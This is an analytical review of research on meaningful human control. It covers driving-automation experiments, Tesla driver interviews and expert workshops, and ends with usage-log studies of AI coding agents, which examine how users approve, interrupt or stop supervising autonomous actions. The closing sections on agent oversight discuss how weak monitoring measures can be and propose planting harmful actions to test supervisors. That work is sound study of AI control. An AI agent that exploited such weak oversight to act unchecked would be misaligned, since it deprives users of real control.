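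With 15 tests, one success could easily be luck. If none of the links existed, tests at the 5% level would still produce 15 × 0.05 = 0.75 significant results on average. Half of these would point in the wrong direction, so the expected number of false confirmations is about 0.38. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false confirmation would be 1 − 0.975¹⁵, or about 32%.

The conflict result is stronger than that, however. Its p-value of 0.001 passes even the strict Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests (0.05 / 15 ≈ 0.0033). It would still pass if the correction included the eight comparisons between modes (0.05 / 23 ≈ 0.0022). The link is therefore probably real, at least for people like the participants.

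The link between conflict and feeling understood may hold only for traded control. When the dissertation analyses the modes separately, the slope is −0.44 under traded control and −0.04 under shared control. Each analysis uses half the data, and Suryana does not test whether the two slopes differ. But conflict was almost unrelated to feeling understood under shared control, where it should be most informative because the driver and the motor can push against each other for the whole trip.

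Behaviour and feeling may still be related despite the 14 failures, because an experiment with 24 participants could have missed modest links. Most measures also covered the whole trial, and a three-second struggle over the wheel takes up only 3% of a 103-second trip. In their written answers, participants tended to describe particular moments, such as a badly timed return to the lane, so George and colleagues recommend measuring individual events.

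The statistical model may also have hidden some links. It included all the behavioural measures at once, so each slope describes one measure with the others held constant. Under shared control, a takeover is by definition the start of a conflict, so the number of takeovers may explain little more once the model has accounted for conflict.

### Slower reactions and more felt control

For one of the 14 failed predictions, the effect was significant but in the opposite direction. Participants who reacted later to the fault felt more in control (slope = 0.24, p = 0.014).

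George and colleagues consider two explanations for why later reactions went with a stronger feeling of control. The first is that people who feel in control may relax and so react late. The researchers doubt this because participants felt more in control under shared control and also reacted faster. That objection is not decisive, since the model already accounts for the mode, and reaction time was measured differently in the two modes. Within each mode the slope was positive, though not significant. The second explanation is that a late reaction requires a bigger correction, which feels more like being in charge.

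The finding may also be due to chance, since its p-value of 0.014 is well above the corrected threshold of 0.0033. If it holds up, it would be a problem for anyone who uses reaction time as an indicator of control, like the manufacturer in the invented lane-keeping case. The drivers with the best reaction-time scores would be the ones who felt least in control, and the manufacturer would have to decide whether to rely on the scores or on what drivers reported feeling.

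Other surprising patterns deserve less attention. The dissertation reports 189 slopes, one for each pairing of nine behavioural measures with seven ratings, across all automated trials and within each mode. Sixteen are significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about nine.

### Feeling understood by a fixed controller

Participants rated the statement that the car understood their intentions. Taken literally, the statement was false in every trial, because the automation followed a recorded path with fixed settings and could not adapt to anyone. Yet the ratings varied, and they fell as steering conflict rose.

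George and colleagues conclude that the ratings reflect how well the design matched drivers' expectations. They add that careful tuning may make people feel understood without any intelligence or adaptation. Such tuning helps make a car pleasant to drive, but it is a problem for a questionnaire meant to measure shared understanding, because a manufacturer could raise its score by weakening the motor. Below 0.2 newton metres, the conflict is zero by definition, even if the recorded path leads into a motorcyclist.

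The ratings are also poor evidence of tracking by the automation. The recorded path would have been the same whether the driver was late for work or had a sleeping child in the back. The car as a whole responded to the driver only because the driver could push it off that path.

A follow-up experiment could compare this controller with one that does adapt to the driver, after tuning both to produce the same amount of conflict. If participants rated them equally, the statement would be measuring smooth steering. More generally, a questionnaire about control should include cases where the researchers know the true answer, so they can check whether the ratings match it.

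### The written answers and the sample

After the last trial, participants described situations in which they had or had not felt in control, understood or responsible. Several mentioned how easily they could override the car. Forces that opposed their intentions reduced their sense of control in both modes, and some found it hard to readjust after abrupt handovers under traded control.

Their answers about responsibility were less predictable. One participant felt more responsible because the system was new and did not seem trustworthy. Another felt less responsible under shared control when the wheel seemed to force certain moves. A third felt less responsible under traded control because they could let the wheel turn by itself. So a driver can feel less responsible either because the automation intervenes too forcefully or because it needs too little input.

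Two coders sorted these answers into factors and agreed on 38 of 57 (67%). Cohen's kappa was −0.20, which is worse than chance, but this is largely due to how kappa treats one-sided data. Each coder marked more than 80% of the factors as present, so under kappa the agreement expected by chance is about 72%. Gwet's AC1, a statistic that assumes much less chance agreement, was 0.54.

George and colleagues prefer the second figure. Neither figure is very informative, because the coders never both marked a factor as absent. That is probably because the list contained only topics that a coder had already found. The plain count of 38 out of 57 is easier to interpret, and it indicates moderate reliability at best. The coders then resolved their differences by discussion and kept 47 factors.

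The participants were also very similar. They were students and researchers at Delft, aged 23 to 36, whom the team recruited through flyers, personal contacts and other participants. George and colleagues therefore present the results as preliminary evidence for their method and make no general claims about drivers.

### The sense of agency

Psychologists have studied felt control for decades as the "sense of agency", the experience of controlling one's actions and, through them, events in the world. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, distinguish two levels of it. The feeling of agency is an automatic experience that people rarely notice until something goes wrong. The judgement of agency is a conscious conclusion reached afterwards, such as "I caused that". Questionnaires like the one in the driving experiment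 measure judgements.

Researchers often measure the feeling of control indirectly, through intentional binding, in which a voluntary action and its result seem closer together in time than they were. In a typical experiment, a participant presses a key, hears a tone a fraction of a second later, and estimates the interval. If the interval was 500 milliseconds and the estimate is 440, the error is −60 milliseconds. An average error below zero is a sign of binding, once researchers have accounted for how the length of the interval itself affects the error. Participants do not know what their estimates will reveal, so they cannot easily give the answer they think is expected.

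Binding also occurs in more realistic tasks. In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) had people supervise aircraft with different autopilot settings. Binding depended strongly on the level of automation and was related to participants' explicit judgements of agency. The sense of agency declined as the automation took over first the choice of heading and then its execution.

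In a master's thesis at Radboud University, *Empirical Foundations for Meaningful Human Control*, Tiebosch (2024) proposes using the sense of agency as evidence of meaningful human control. Tiebosch starts from experiments in which help from a machine did not weaken the sense of agency. In one, participants used a keyboard to move a dot across a screen. They generally rated their agency higher when a computer helped, even though it did not carry out many of their commands. A later experiment found a similar effect when participants knew about the help in advance.

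Tiebosch takes this as support for the tracking condition. The computer ignored some proximal intentions, such as moving left at one moment, but it served the more distal goal of reaching the target, and people felt in control. Tiebosch similarly explains Berberian and colleagues' results by saying that automation weakened agency because it took the decisions away from the participants. Intentional binding could then help assess whether a system is aligned with what people intend.

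In a simulator study in *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* (2019), drivers reported less agency with steering assistance than in manual driving, even though the assistance steered only when the car was leaving the road. But in *Deceleration Assistance Mitigated the Trade-off Between Sense of Agency and Driving Performance*, automatic braking made drivers safer and they kept their sense of agency. They were already trying to slow down, so the system helped them do what they intended.

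### Where felt and actual control separate

The experiment with the dot can also count against Tiebosch's proposal. Participants felt more control when the computer carried out fewer of their commands. That feeling was accurate if control means serving the distal goal, but wrong if it means influence over what the dot did. We can't tell from the ratings which definition is right, because we would expect people to like succeeding under either one. Tiebosch also cites research in which people felt more agency when they performed better, even when they knew that something else had manipulated their performance. A measure that rises with good results has the same weakness as the record of the classifier that detected snow instead of wolves.

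Didion and colleagues found the opposite mismatch, in which people had influence without feeling it. In their second experiment, 50 people played a simple online game. In one condition, they pressed the left or right arrow key, a synthetic voice repeated the direction, and a character moved that way and won or lost points. In the other, they pressed the space bar and the computer picked a direction at random.

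Participants judged the interval between the key press and the voice to be about 42 milliseconds shorter than it was, which indicates binding. They showed no binding for the interval between the voice and the movement. Whether they had chosen the direction did not affect either result. Their conscious judgements reflected their actual role much more accurately. Those who had chosen the direction and won points mostly said that they had caused the movement, while those who had pressed the space bar mostly said that they had not.

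Someone who relied on binding would therefore find no sign of agency over an outcome that participants had chosen deliberately. Participants did not estimate the whole interval from the key press to the movement, so binding may still occur across the entire chain. Even so, the finding is a reason for caution about using binding to measure agency with systems that act on instructions. A commander who sends out a drone, or a manager who sets the pass mark for hiring software, influences outcomes through a chain of events that may take hours or months, so estimates in milliseconds cannot test that influence.

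The game also allows felt control to be checked against actual control, which the steering questionnaire did not. Participants had no influence over the direction after pressing the space bar, and they mostly recognised this. In Douer and Meyer's experiments with factory inspectors, felt responsibility also closely followed people's measured share of the decisions. People seem to judge their own influence fairly accurately in simple tasks where they quickly see what their choices do. On the rural road, the driver and the motor were turning the same wheel, which made it much harder to tell what each had done.

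Felt control matters even when it is inaccurate. Tiebosch cites research linking a weak sense of agency to disowning responsibility, and a driver who feels like a passenger may stop watching the road. Didion and colleagues recommend designing systems that prompt people to reflect on what they have caused, since the automatic feeling of control is unreliable. An assessor should record felt control separately from actual influence, because the most dangerous car may be one whose drivers feel in control but can avoid only half of the simulated collisions.

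### Tracking, tracing and the steering record

Suryana's dissertation combines the simulator experiment with interviews with Tesla users. It concludes that recordings of behaviour can show aspects of tracking if analysts look at specific events, but that recordings alone cannot establish tracing.

The conclusion about tracking is plausible but rests on little evidence. The dissertation describes steering torque, conflict, reaction times and interventions as closely linked to drivers' perceptions, but only one of the 15 predicted links held. Conflict, when it occurs, does at least clearly mean that the automation is steering against the driver's immediate intention.

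Conflict between the driver and the automation does not by itself show that the automation should have given way. In this experiment the driver was always right about the motorcyclist and the automation always wrong. George and colleagues want future studies to include the reverse, such as a car that detects a vehicle in the driver's blind spot. If the motor then resisted the driver's swerve, conflict would be high because the car was responding to a more distal reason, the driver's wish to arrive alive. An analyst could not distinguish that case from one where the automation was wrong using the torque readings alone.

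For tracing, the two measures expected to correlate with felt responsibility were takeovers and path deviation, and neither did. Participants rated their responsibility fairly high in both modes, apparently because the researchers had told them that supervising the car was their job. George and colleagues find this troubling, since people may accept responsibility for a system whose design makes it hard for them to prevent a crash. The recordings also could not show whether drivers had the understanding that tracing requires. A driver who steers clear of the motorcyclist could produce the same recording whether she expects to answer for a crash herself or assumes that the manufacturer would.

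## Evidence from systems in everyday use

Interviews can reveal whom drivers expect to be held responsible for a crash, which steering records can't. In *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025) used 103 interviews with Tesla users to judge whether two systems already on the road, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta (FSD Beta), were under meaningful human control. Tesla designed Autopilot for highways, while FSD Beta was unfinished software that also drove on city streets. Both were level 2 systems, so the driver had to supervise them constantly.

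### Who the drivers were

Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023) conducted the interviews by video call between February and June 2022 for *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, to find out how drivers' habits changed as they got used to automation. The interviews lasted 78 minutes on average. Drivers read the questions on their own screens and worked through them while the interviewer mostly listened. Nobody mentioned meaningful human control to the drivers, and Suryana and colleagues applied that concept to the transcripts later.

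The drivers came from online Tesla communities. Their average age was 43, 91% were men and 30% were engineers. Most (82%) had FSD Beta, which Tesla then offered only to selected owners, such as those with high scores for safe driving. These drivers probably view Tesla more favorably and drive more carefully than others. That makes their admissions of bad habits more convincing, but the percentages don't apply to Tesla drivers in general.

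Suryana and colleagues left out four interviews in German to avoid mistranslations, which left 99. (Nordhoff and colleagues had counted five in German, and a quotation from one of them still appears in the results.)

### Tracking in four safety features

Tracking is the condition that a system responds to the relevant people's reasons. To assess it, the researchers considered two parties, the driver and Tesla, and one reason, safety. They looked at automatic emergency braking, collision warnings, blind-spot monitoring, and lane departure avoidance, which steers the car back into its lane.

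They judged each feature by two criteria: whether the car behaved as Tesla describes on its website, and whether the driver felt safe and trusted the feature. The first was adapted from an industry standard on the safety of intended functions.

The interviewer had not asked about these features, so the researchers used a program to search the transcripts for pairs of words, such as "emergency" and "braking" or their synonyms, within 20 words of each other. They then read each passage and marked it as positive or negative on both criteria. The search probably missed many relevant passages. For example, it would have skipped a driver's complaint that the car slammed on the brakes for a shadow, because the complaint has no word for "emergency".

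| Feature | Met both criteria | Worked as described, but the driver disliked it | Met neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind-spot monitoring | Showed vehicles the driver could not see | – | Sunlight blinded a camera |
| Lane departure avoidance | Held the lane on long or complicated highway trips and spared drivers constant small corrections | Passed too close to parked cars | Stayed in the wrong lane |
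| Collision warnings | Warned of unseen hazards | Warned about cars still far away | Gave false alarms, missed hazards, and beeped after every software restart |
| Emergency braking | Braked for hazards the driver had missed | Braked hesitantly in heavy traffic | Braked for nothing, or ignored debris |

More than 80% of the passages about blind-spot monitoring and lane departure avoidance were positive on both criteria. Emergency braking and collision warnings had similar numbers of successes and failures. When a feature did not work as described, no driver felt good about it.

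Some of the coding decisions are debatable. In one case, the car stayed in a lane that had become a turning lane and drove straight on. Suryana and colleagues write that the feature was working as intended because it kept the car in its lane, but they also classify the case as a failure to work as intended. They recommend that future studies compare the judgements of several coders, but do not report such a comparison themselves.

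Using Tesla's own description as the standard also makes the test easier to pass if Tesla promises less. If the website said that emergency braking might ignore debris, a car that drove over a plank would pass. Many cars that cannot drive themselves also have all four features, and the assessment of tracking barely covers what sets FSD Beta apart, such as turning at junctions and following a route through a city.

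### Tracing in drivers' habits

For tracing, Suryana and colleagues chose the driver as the person who must understand the system and their own responsibility, because Tesla assigns responsibility to drivers. Drivers must agree to keep their hands on the wheel and remain in control before they can use Autopilot. The researchers also took their criteria from Tesla's instructions. They grouped the drivers' answers into themes and kept only those that at least five drivers mentioned.

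| Criterion | Themes in the answers, with the number of drivers |
|---|---|
| Knowledge: keep both hands on the wheel | Both hands (39), one hand (13), depends on which system is on (16) |
| Knowledge: stay alert | Watching the surroundings (17), attention on highways (7), depends on which system is on (26) |
| Capability: be ready to correct the car | Control of the wheel (19), control of the pedals (10), depends on which system is on (28) |
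| Moral awareness: remain responsible | Agrees (19) |

Drivers were more vigilant with FSD Beta because they expected it to make mistakes. With Autopilot on a familiar highway, many relaxed. One said they no longer paid full attention on roads they knew. Others rested a hand on the wheel just heavily enough to register on the sensor that checks for hands. Nordhoff and colleagues had found worse behavior in the same interviews, including hanging weights on the wheel to defeat the sensor and falling asleep.

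Drivers accepted responsibility much more consistently. One expected to lose in court if they blamed Autopilot, and no theme of refusing responsibility emerged. But the question about responsibility does not appear in the published questionnaire, and the researchers inferred its wording from drivers who read it aloud. The five-driver minimum could also leave out a view or dangerous habit that only four drivers reported.

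All these answers depend on memory. The drivers had used Autopilot for 27 months on average, so to say what they "typically" do, they had to sum up about two years of driving. Frightening stops are easier to remember than routine commutes. The drivers also knew which answers Tesla would want, and the researchers were recording them on video.

Another problem is that the two tracing criteria called "knowledge" mostly measure obedience. A driver who knows exactly how much weight the sensor needs understands the rule and is choosing to get around it. Suryana and colleagues accept that drivers knew they had to stay alert and so formally met the knowledge requirement, but later list drivers' failure to follow the rules as a failure of tracing. In the original theory, someone who understands the risks and ignores them can clearly be held responsible.

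The interviews give better evidence of a gap between responsibility and ability. Drivers accept that a crash would be their fault, but they can't stay attentive for hours while the car is driving well. This violates Flemisch's rule that nobody should have more responsibility than ability.

### A verdict without a pass mark

Suryana and colleagues conclude that Autopilot and FSD Beta "do not fully satisfy" the requirements of meaningful human control. They set no threshold in advance, and the word "fully" makes the conclusion hard to dispute. One of the propositions accompanying Suryana's dissertation predicts that nobody will ever hear a system described as fully under meaningful human control. If that is right, the same conclusion would apply to every system.

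Another proposition is that operators will keep feeling responsible only if they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. In the interviews, perceived danger seems to have kept drivers attentive, but they still felt responsible even when they relaxed. Keeping drivers worried would also have a drawback, since 25 of them told Nordhoff and colleagues that FSD Beta increased their workload and 19 that it made driving more stressful.

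### The same interviews, counted differently

In an earlier paper, *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024) compared drivers' feelings of safety and trust with whether the car did what they wanted. They used the same 103 interviews as the later paper and also analysed 99 of them, so agreement between the papers is not a replication.

The 2024 paper searched for words about accelerating, braking, changing lanes and keeping in lane that occurred near words about safety or trust. Added up over the four tasks, the passages divide as follows:

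| What the driver expressed | The car did what the driver wanted | It did not |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling safe | 41 | 13 |
| Feeling unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trust | 22 | 2 |
| Lack of trust | 1 | 9 |

The association looks very strong, partly because the researchers often judged both the car's behaviour and the driver's feelings from the same few sentences. A driver who feels unsafe will usually describe the car as having done something wrong.

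In 15 passages, however, drivers felt safe or trusted the car although it had not done what they wanted. One driver felt very safe because they kept a foot near the accelerator to override sudden braking. This confidence came from the driver's own ability to intervene, so it is not evidence of tracking by the car.

The 2025 paper found no such exceptions in the same transcripts. It covered different features and counted departures from Tesla's description as failures, while the 2024 paper counted departures from the driver's wishes. Readers who saw only one of the papers would reach different conclusions about whether people can feel safe in a car that makes mistakes, depending on which one they read.

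### What has changed since 2022

Tesla added "(Supervised)" to the name Full Self-Driving after California regulators accused it of misleading customers (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*). Ott reported in January 2026 that the product was still a level 2 system and that Tesla had introduced a new version the previous autumn (*Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*). Another version was rolling out in November 2026, and the driver must still watch the road.

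The users have changed too. By early 2023, Tesla had given FSD Beta to about 160,000 selected owners. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reports that anyone in the United States with a suitable car can now subscribe for $99 a month. Tesla also promotes the system to older people, with a video of a 93-year-old using it to visit her family. A lawyer told Osmonbekov that the people who would benefit most are often the least able to supervise the car. For example, one driver interviewed in 2022 had no peripheral vision on the right and greatly valued the blind-spot display, but would struggle to notice if it missed a car.

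The 2022 numbers therefore describe an older product and a different group of drivers, but the pattern behind them may now matter more. Drivers supervised FSD Beta closely because it made frequent mistakes. If newer versions make fewer, drivers may supervise them less closely on city streets, as they did with Autopilot on highways. Nobody has repeated the interviews to check whether this has happened.

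American regulators are now asking some of the same questions. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million Teslas. The agency is examining whether drivers had any warning, or enough time to respond, when cars ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road. In March 2026 it stepped up a separate investigation into whether the cars detect when glare or dust has reduced what their cameras can see. The interviewee whose camera was blinded by sunlight had described that problem four years earlier.

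### What examiners and experts report

People who train, test or regulate drivers see many more drivers than an interviewer can. For *A practitioner’s View of Driver Training for automated driving From Driving Examiners*, Heikoop, Calvert and colleagues (2020) held a two-hour focus group with 11 Dutch driving examiners in September 2018.

All 11 agreed that drivers should not have to monitor an automated car. They monitor learner drivers for a living and find it very demanding. They considered SAE levels 3 and 4 ill-defined and recommended abolishing both. They also worried that the car could surprise its driver. For example, a driver may forget to switch off adaptive cruise control when leaving a busy highway, and the car then accelerates on the exit ramp because traffic no longer holds it back.

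They disagreed about the remedy. Some thought people could learn how an automated car behaves only by using it repeatedly, while others wanted step-by-step training first. Some also argued that carmakers have automated the wrong tasks, because the car takes over easy ones such as steering and leaves drivers to handle difficult situations with skills they no longer practise.

Calvert and Zgonnikov (2025), in *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles*, report on a workshop with 11 experts from universities, research institutes, industry and government. The experts found that drivers' control at levels 2 and 3 is often not meaningful, because drivers cannot do everything the task requires and misunderstand the system. Some drivers do not know which mode the car is in. The experts thought it unrealistic and potentially dangerous to expect a level 3 driver to step in when needed.

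Neither event produced measurements. Heikoop and colleagues worked from minutes and the lead author's recollections, and they point out that the conclusions are their own. The workshop opened with a presentation on why meaningful human control matters, and small groups then discussed where it was lacking, so they were always likely to find that it was. Suryana helped take notes at the workshop, and Calvert and Zgonnikov cite the Tesla interviews as support. The examiners' views are more independent because the examiners met before FSD Beta existed, although the same university organised their discussion.

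The workshop's most useful suggestion for measurement was to renew a car's safety certificate whenever a software update changes how it drives. Assessments of human control would also need to be repeated after such updates, because a result for the 2022 FSD Beta is weak evidence about a car that has received four years of updates.

### Usage logs for software agents

Software agents are programs that use tools to act, for example by running code or sending messages. They log every action, so researchers can count what users do instead of asking them to recall it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) does this for Claude Code, the company's programming agent.

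By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Users can switch to automatic approval and can interrupt the agent while it works. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

| Measure | Starting point | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% among users with fewer than 50 sessions | Over 40% among users with 750 |
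| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% among users with about 10 sessions | About 9% among more experienced users |
| Turn length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds | Under 25 minutes, autumn 2025 | Over 45 minutes, January 2026 |
| Interventions per session by Anthropic's own staff | 5.4, August 2025 | 3.3, December 2025 |

Most turns are far shorter, and the median stayed at around 45 seconds throughout. The longest turns became somewhat shorter again after mid-January, as many new users joined.

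Turn length is a rough guide to how long an agent works unattended. The log records when the agent stopped, but not whether the user watched throughout a 45-minute turn or was away. Turn length also depends on how fast the model generates output. Anthropic has released a mode that generates output 2.5 times as fast. If generating output took up the whole turn, this mode would shorten a 45-minute turn to 18 minutes, and the agent would appear less autonomous even though the user had supervised it no more closely.

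Anthropic also studied almost a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A human was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on the most complex ones. Overall, 73% of actions appeared to have a human in the loop and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude assigned these labels, and manual checks showed that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true shares of actions with human involvement are probably lower.

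### Why fewer approvals can mean two things

The drop in approvals could mean that users have stopped paying attention, like the Autopilot drivers on familiar highways. Anthropic thinks it more likely that experienced users have changed how they supervise. New users can refuse an action before it happens, so they have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

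This is plausible, partly because constant approval is a poor form of control. The software developer Simon Willison wrote in August 2026 that people who must click "OK" every few steps get tired of it and will not keep an agent safe. He preferred an automatic mode that blocks harmful actions, but noted that it would still have allowed the action in 11% of the cases under discussion.

But the interruption rate alone doesn't measure how well a user controls an agent. Suppose two users each oversee 1,000 turns, 50 of which contain a harmful mistake, and each interrupts 90 turns, a rate of 9%. One interrupts at random and can expect to stop four or five of the mistakes. The other stops 30 of them and interrupts 60 harmless turns. A third user, who approves every action by reflex, has the highest approval rate but stops none of the mistakes.

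Users' reasons for interrupting make the interruption rate a little easier to interpret. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied corrections or missing technical context, 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% happened because the user had enough help to carry on alone. If the 32% also held for experienced users, who interrupt 9% of turns, they would be correcting or informing the agent in about 3% of turns.

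Automatic approval might have risen without anyone changing their habits. Suppose 20 of 100 new users always approve automatically and the other 80 never do. If all 20 become regular users but only 30 of the 80 do, the rate rises from 20% among new users to 40% among regular users (20 out of 50). The real users with 750 sessions were unusual. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so they had averaged at least five sessions a day by the time Anthropic published in mid-February. Following the same people over time would show how much of the rise came from changed habits.

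Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which comes from outside Anthropic, combines Claude Code logs with data from GitHub, where programmers store and review code. It defines a turn as the activity between two human inputs and focuses on the longest turns. Linking supervision to results is a step forward, but the results are measures of productivity, and a team can produce a lot of code that nobody has checked. Jellyfish sells analytics software and its data are proprietary, so the study is a second company's view of Claude Code.

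Measures based on turns are also becoming less informative. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, Osmani describes setups in which an agent takes tasks from a queue, passes them to other agents and involves a person only when something fails. If eight agents each work for ten minutes in parallel, the log can show eight short turns, even though one person was responsible for 80 minutes of work and could have watched only a fraction of it.

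### Who can see the records

Logs can correct people's accounts of what happened. In June 2026 a Tesla crashed into a house in Texas and killed a woman inside. Local authorities first reported that the driver-assistance system was engaged. Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* reports that federal investigators later found the driver had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. Tesla's head of AI had already published that finding in June.

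Outsiders often have to wait for such data or do without. In October 2026 a Tesla hit a parked police car in California and seriously injured two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on. His statement was the main evidence at first, although it could be checked against the car's logs. Hill and Parkinson (2026) found in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* that redactions in federal crash records limit what the public can learn from them.

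Anthropic's figures raise the same difficulty, because privacy rules prevented even its own researchers from reading the underlying conversations, and outsiders have only the published totals. Anthropic uses the figures to argue that regulators should ask whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene, rather than require a human to approve every action. The advice is reasonable, since reflexive approvals provide little oversight, but it comes from the company that sells the agent and holds the logs.

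An independent tester could check it without access to those logs. The tester would recruit experienced users, plant harmful actions in some of their sessions, and compare how many of those actions the users stop with automatic approval on and off.
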